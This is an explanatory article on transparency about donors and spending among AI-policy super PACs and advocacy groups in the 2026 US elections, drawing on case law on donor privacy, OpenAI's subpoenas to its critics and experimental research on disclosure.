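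Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) led by two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. According to FEC filings that Koltai reviewed before the election, it gave $24.3 million to three super PACs: $1 million to Public First, $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values (for Republicans). The total was up from at least $5.5 million by May.

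When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million donation in February, many people expected it to pay for campaign ads. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* later revealed that the company had barred its use in federal elections. The donor's name, the sum and the date were public, but without the purpose they misled people about how well funded pro-safety candidates would be. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and stated that neither gift could be used to influence federal, state or local elections.

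The restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for Public First Action's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. A 501(c)(4) also may not make elections its main activity, so $40 million for education lets it spend more on campaigns. The restriction does mean that the $24.3 million must have come from other donors, whose names the public does not know. By the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

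A few people gave directly to the super PACs, so their names became public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million in May, but the donation only appeared in filings released in mid-July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). By then the network's most expensive race, a Democratic primary in New York in June, was over.

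Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Cohen said the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. That is true, but Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue and accuses Leading the Future of concealing its real aims. Transformer accepted that undisclosed donors are far less dangerous than an undisclosed flaw in a powerful AI model. Still, voters have the same reason to ask who paid for an ad, whichever side ran it.

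### Payments through two Delaware companies

The most serious legal complaint against Leading the Future's network concerns the recipients of its spending rather than its donors. Super PACs must name anyone they pay more than $200 in a year and report the date, amount and purpose. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center alleged that American Mission and Think Big had evaded this rule by sending nearly all their payments through two companies.

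| | American Mission | Think Big |
|---|---|---|
| Company paid | Summit Ridge Media Group | Lantern Production Consultants |
| Share of the super PAC's spending, per the complaint | About 94% | About 97% |
| Company formed | October 30, 2025, in Delaware | October 30, 2025, in Delaware |
| Address | A mail center in Nevada | A mailbox rental branch in Nevada |
| Other known clients | A Florida committee funded by Leading the Future | None |
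| Paid by late October 2026 | $17.4 million | $21.3 million |

The last row comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of FEC records by Sledge (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). The payments cover services such as polling, text messages and television advertising, and a single new company would not normally provide all of them.

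A 1983 FEC opinion allows a committee to report only its main contractor and not the subcontractors. In that case the contractor was separate from the committee, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail all three tests. It cites the 1996 Senate campaign of Louis "Woody" Jenkins, who used another firm to pay a phone-bank company linked to the white supremacist David Duke, to keep the company's name out of his reports. The FEC treated this as a violation.

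The law is less settled than this suggests. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint because they held that a committee must report whom its contractor pays only if the contractor is a mere conduit. The Campaign Legal Center is challenging that dismissal in court. Its evidence about the two Delaware companies is strong but circumstantial, since it could not find out who runs them or whom they paid. Leading the Future has defended the arrangement as legal. In late October the FEC lacked the quorum to act on the complaint, which was still unresolved when people voted.

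Hiding a contractor's name is less serious than hiding a donor's, because voters learn little from a pollster's name about who wants a candidate to win. But hiding a contractor's name can conceal illegal coordination if a super PAC and a candidate's campaign use the same firm.

### What the money bought

Sledge reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single race. (Think Big's payments to Lantern happened to total the same amount.) In that race, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, which is slightly more than Sledge's figure for the race. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

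Both networks spent much less in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. As of a week before the vote, Public First had spent only $1.1 million on the general election.

Totals for "AI money" can differ by a factor of three, depending on which committees someone includes and whether they count money raised or money spent. After the election, White's tracker put spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That probably includes some smaller committees, because the two networks' figures add up to a little over $60 million. White's separate estimate in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) is similar. It put crypto and AI super PACs together at $250 million, of which crypto accounted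 for $170 million, leaving $80 million for AI. In June, *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group critical of the large technology companies, had listed over $237 million raised by 17 committees.

### The two networks compared

| What a voter might ask | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Who funded the election ads? | Named donors, in FEC reports | Mostly unnamed; at least $24.3 million came through the 501(c)(4) |
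| Who funds the advocacy group? | Leading the Future and possibly others, through Build American AI | Anthropic, which gave $40 million; most other donors are unnamed |
| How much did each donor give? | Public for the super PACs, though easy to count twice; not public for Build American AI | Public for Anthropic and for direct gifts to the super PACs |
| When did they give? | Dated in FEC reports | Dated for Anthropic and direct gifts; Amodei's became public after the New York primary |
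| What was the money for? | Elections for the super PACs; unknown for gifts to Build American AI | Education only for Anthropic's gifts, as the public learned later; unknown for unnamed donors |
| Who received the spending? | Two Delaware companies, with the final recipients unknown | The complaint does not cover its super PACs |

Leading the Future disclosed more about who paid to influence the election, which is what matters most to a voter. Public First Action could close most of its disclosure gap by naming the donors behind the $24.3 million and giving the size of each gift. Leading the Future would need to name Build American AI's donors and the contractors that Summit Ridge and Lantern paid.

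## Donor privacy, and whether disclosure works

The people who gave Public First Action its $24.3 million may have good reasons to stay anonymous. An engineer at an AI company might not want her employer to know that she pays for ads in favor of regulating it. A military contractor might worry about the Defense Department, which attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026. Other donors are modest or want to avoid calls from fundraisers.

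The usual example of disclosure harming donors is Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. State law made public the name and employer of anyone who gave $100 or more. The artistic director of the California Musical Theatre resigned after artists complained about his $1,000 gift to the campaign for the ban. In 2014 Brendan Eich resigned as chief executive of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, because of a $1,000 gift he had made to the same campaign six years earlier. He had been in the job for less than two weeks.

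The argument for privacy doesn't depend on sympathy for Eich, who many people thought deserved the criticism. Customers may boycott whomever they like, but anyone can use a public list of donors against any unpopular cause. Disclosure also hurts some groups more than others. A trade association whose members are Google and Meta will survive some bad publicity, but a group with three large donors loses much of its budget if one of them is scared off. Publishing the names also makes it easy for opponents to attack a group's funding instead of answering its arguments. David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" is about who pays for warnings about AI, not whether the warnings are correct. Safety advocates do the same when they dismiss a paper because Meta funded its authors.

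### How the courts have ruled

US law on donor privacy began with a case about a membership list. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organization, from the state for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered it to hand over its members' names and fined it $100,000 when it refused. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP. Members whose names had been revealed earlier had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, and the names had little to do with whether the organization should have registered. The justices reasoned that people who expect such treatment will leave a group or never join, so forced disclosure can restrict freedom of association without banning anything.

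*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) applied similar reasoning to campaign money but upheld disclosure. Congress had required political committees to report anyone who gave more than $100 a year. The Court used a test called "exacting scrutiny," which requires the government to show a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important public interest. It accepted that disclosing donors' names helps voters judge candidates, discourages corruption and lets officials enforce contribution limits. However, a minor party could get an exemption by showing a "reasonable probability" that its donors would face threats, harassment or reprisals, as the Socialist Workers Party did in 1982.

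*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure rules for Citizens United's ads promoting a film that attacked Hillary Clinton. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that disclosure lets voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages." Citizens United had named its donors for years and could not point to any reprisals. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on disclosure, citing the treatment of Proposition 8 donors. Kennedy expected the internet to make disclosure prompt and useful, but it does not reveal the original donors when a 501(c)(4) passes on their money without naming them.

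In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down, by 6 to 3, a California rule that required every charity raising money in the state to give the attorney general a copy of Schedule B with its donors' names. The state promised confidentiality but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of these documents online. It said it needed the lists to catch fraud, but its investigators had hardly ever used them to start a case, and they could have asked for a charity's list when they suspected something. The ruling applied to all charities, not only those whose donors faced threats. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority no longer made groups prove that disclosure would harm their donors.

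The most recent case involves a single group, First Choice Women's Resource Centers, which runs anti-abortion pregnancy centers in New Jersey. The state's attorney general subpoenaed its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and places of employment. According to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026), the state wanted to ask a sample of donors whether they had wrongly believed that the centers provided abortions. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) stress in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the subpoena caused injury when it was issued, before any court had enforced it, because the demand itself would deter donors.

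Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that demands for donors' names can chill association even if only officials will see them, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026). He added that these rights "carry special significance for political, social, religious, and other minorities" (The Washington Times, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union supports abortion rights but backed First Choice, the New Jersey anti-abortion center, on this issue, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears*.

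The ruling is narrower than it may sound. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) says it has significant implications for donor privacy, but Americans United for Life's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), which celebrates the result, concedes that the opinion focuses on "a narrow procedural question about standing." The U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether New Jersey may have the donors' names.

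Courts accept disclosure more readily for elections because donors' names inform voters, who have to choose by a fixed date, and because a winning candidate can repay a donor with favors. Election rules also cover only spending meant to influence a vote. Alabama and California wanted names for their own enforcement work, which they could have done without them. A gift to a charity may support dozens of projects over many years, so a list of the charity's donors reveals much more about their beliefs than about any one decision.

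Lobbying falls in between. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954) the Court upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to disclose their funding, because Congress wanted to know "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much." A law requiring Public First Action to name the donors behind its election spending would therefore be much more likely to survive in court than one requiring every AI think tank to publish a donor list. None of these cases prevents a think tank from publishing its list voluntarily.

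### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI demanded the donor lists of several nonprofits that had criticized it. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued to stop its conversion to a for-profit company, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena other opponents of the conversion. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven subpoenaed nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Encode (three employees) and The Midas Project (one employee).

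OpenAI asked Encode to identify everyone who had ever given it money, with the amount and date of each contribution. A full disclosure would contain the same information, plus the purpose of each gift. OpenAI also wanted Encode's communications about Musk, Meta and OpenAI's structure, and everything it had on SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode supported. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, a critic of the company, transcribes all nine requests. The Midas Project got a similar demand for its funders and the amounts and dates of their contributions.

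OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI," according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary asked whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. This is the ordinary conflict-of-interest argument, and in some cases OpenAI had grounds for asking. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. In 2023, Reuters described the Future of Life Institute as funded primarily by Musk's foundation. Musk also reportedly tried to involve Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI.

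The evidence of a connection to Musk was very weak for other groups. OpenAI suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners said they had named the company after the street. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, pointed out that the group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year, so Musk would have had to be "very thrifty about it." The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as saying that Musk "doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him."

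Kwon replied that subpoenas are routine and that lawyers normally start with broad requests and negotiate them down. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had campaigned with several of the groups, called these subpoenas highly unusual. He said Encode's brief already included information on its funding, and that three of the other groups had filed no brief in the case. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, also criticized the company publicly, writing that "this doesn't seem great."

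The subpoenas burdened even groups that did not hand over everything. Calvin estimated that free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said every insurer he approached refused to sell The Midas Project legal coverage, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as its reason. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston blamed the refusals on news coverage of the lawsuit. His account is evidence of what a subpoena can do to a small group, but not of what happens when donors' names become public, because his donors' names apparently stayed private.

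The court seems never to have ruled on the donor lists. In August 2025 a judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering after "having seen the scope" of OpenAI's requests. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported that a magistrate judge, probably in the same order, temporarily blocked further investigation of the bid and of Meta's involvement. By October, Kwon said that the period for gathering evidence had closed and most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

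Although OpenAI is a private company, the First Amendment still mattered because a court would have had to enforce its demands. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California protected the Proposition 8 campaign's internal messages from the couples suing to overturn the measure. It ruled that such information could be demanded only if it was highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere. A question about Musk's money could meet that standard, since OpenAI had accused him of harassment in its own claims. But OpenAI had asked Encode separately about any direct or indirect contribution from Musk, so the request for all funders mostly added people with no known part in the case.

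A demand like this differs from a public disclosure rule in several ways:

| | FEC reporting by super PACs | OpenAI's subpoenas |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Every super PAC, whatever its views | Groups that had criticized OpenAI's conversion |
| Who gets the names | Everyone | OpenAI and others involved in the lawsuit |
| When donors know the rule | Before they give | After they have given |
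| Small gifts | Donors of $200 or less a year can go unnamed | No minimum |
| Other material | Spending and payments | Private communications, including some about legislation |

OpenAI did not apply O'Leary's demand for "transparency" to itself a few months later, when it funded a child-safety coalition whose website did not mention the company. Encode could also have weakened OpenAI's case by publishing a full list of its funders. The brief gave some information about them, but Kwon could still complain that Encode's funding "has not been fully disclosed."

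### Experiments on disclosure

The argument for disclosure assumes that knowing who paid for advice helps an audience judge it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. An adviser who could study the jar more closely gave each of them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high.

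Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 when they kept it secret and about $24 when the participant knew about it. Participants who knew discounted the advice by only about $2, which did not make up for the extra $4. The researchers suggested that some advisers exaggerated to compensate for the expected discount, and that others felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

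Unlike these advisers, a think tank has a reputation to protect, deals with the same congressional staff for years, and can turn down money. *Nothing to Declare* (Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments in which advisers could avoid a conflict of interest. Disclosure made them more likely to avoid it, since they could then say they had no conflict. This suggests that disclosure may do more good by changing which gifts a group accepts than by changing how readers interpret its reports.

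The effect of disclosure also depends on how people learn of a conflict of interest. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people whose adviser disclosed a conflict directly trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it. The pressure fell when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. If aides react the same way, they would do better to learn about a witness's funders from a public register than from the witness in a meeting.

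The evidence on voters is more encouraging. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013) showed people an outside group's attack ad and told some of them about the group's donors. Those who learned about the donors supported the attacked candidate more than those who didn't, which suggests that they discounted the ad. The effect depended partly on how the researchers presented the information. In *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias*, Arthur Lupia (1994) surveyed more than 300 Los Angeles voters about five competing insurance measures. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed voters.

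Both results depend on voters having the information. An ad from American Mission must name American Mission, but federal law does not require it to mention Andreessen Horowitz. California, by contrast, requires many ballot-measure ads to name their largest funders.

For think tank reports, the closest evidence comes from studies of government staff and doctors. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Carey Doberstein (2017) gave policy analysts in British Columbia research summaries and randomly changed the authors' affiliations. The analysts found the same content more credible when it seemed to come from academics than from think tanks or advocacy groups. The study tested affiliations rather than funders, but it shows that the name attached to research can affect how credible professional readers find it.

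Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested funding labels in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of each trial and its stated funder. The 269 doctors who replied were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a pharmaceutical company had funded the trial as when the government had. They discounted rigorous company-funded trials as well as weak ones. This supports the fear that readers will judge the funder instead of the work, although a doctor might reasonably suspect that a company had hidden problems that a summary would not show. An aide reading a company-funded report on AI would also have difficulty ruling out hidden problems.

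### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

The clearest case of a donor pulling back in the AI debate is that of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They never made the second payment. The New York Times reported this on September 30, 2026, but Brockman had already told OpenAI staff on Slack in June that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time," according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

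Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become a distraction at the company. Employees had criticized his gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Ten days before his message, OpenAI had published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal Slack messages. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that employees later pooled more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. That news came out in July, so it is unlikely to explain what Brockman wrote in June.

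Public filings probably played only a supporting role. Fortune (2025) named Brockman as a backer when Leading the Future launched in August 2025, months before the FEC filings showed his gift. The filings confirmed how much he had paid and let reporters check whether the second payment had arrived. The reporting rule may also have encouraged disclosure before any filing, since a super PAC donor knows that his name will come out and has little to lose by announcing it.

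Filings mattered more for another of his gifts, $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported the gift in January 2026, and The Decoder traced the news to FEC filings. By June, a boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) on the public relations trade site Everything-PR. The boycott may have added to the pressure on Brockman, but the figure is the campaign's own, and some of its supporters were probably angrier about Trump than about AI regulation.

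Supporters of disclosure can cite Brockman as a powerful donor who had to answer to the people around him, while supporters of donor privacy can reply that public anger made a donor stop giving to a political cause, which is what they say disclosure does. Brockman could withstand the criticism much more easily than an employee who gave $1,000 could. The unnamed donors to Public First Action have not had to face their colleagues or customers as Brockman did.
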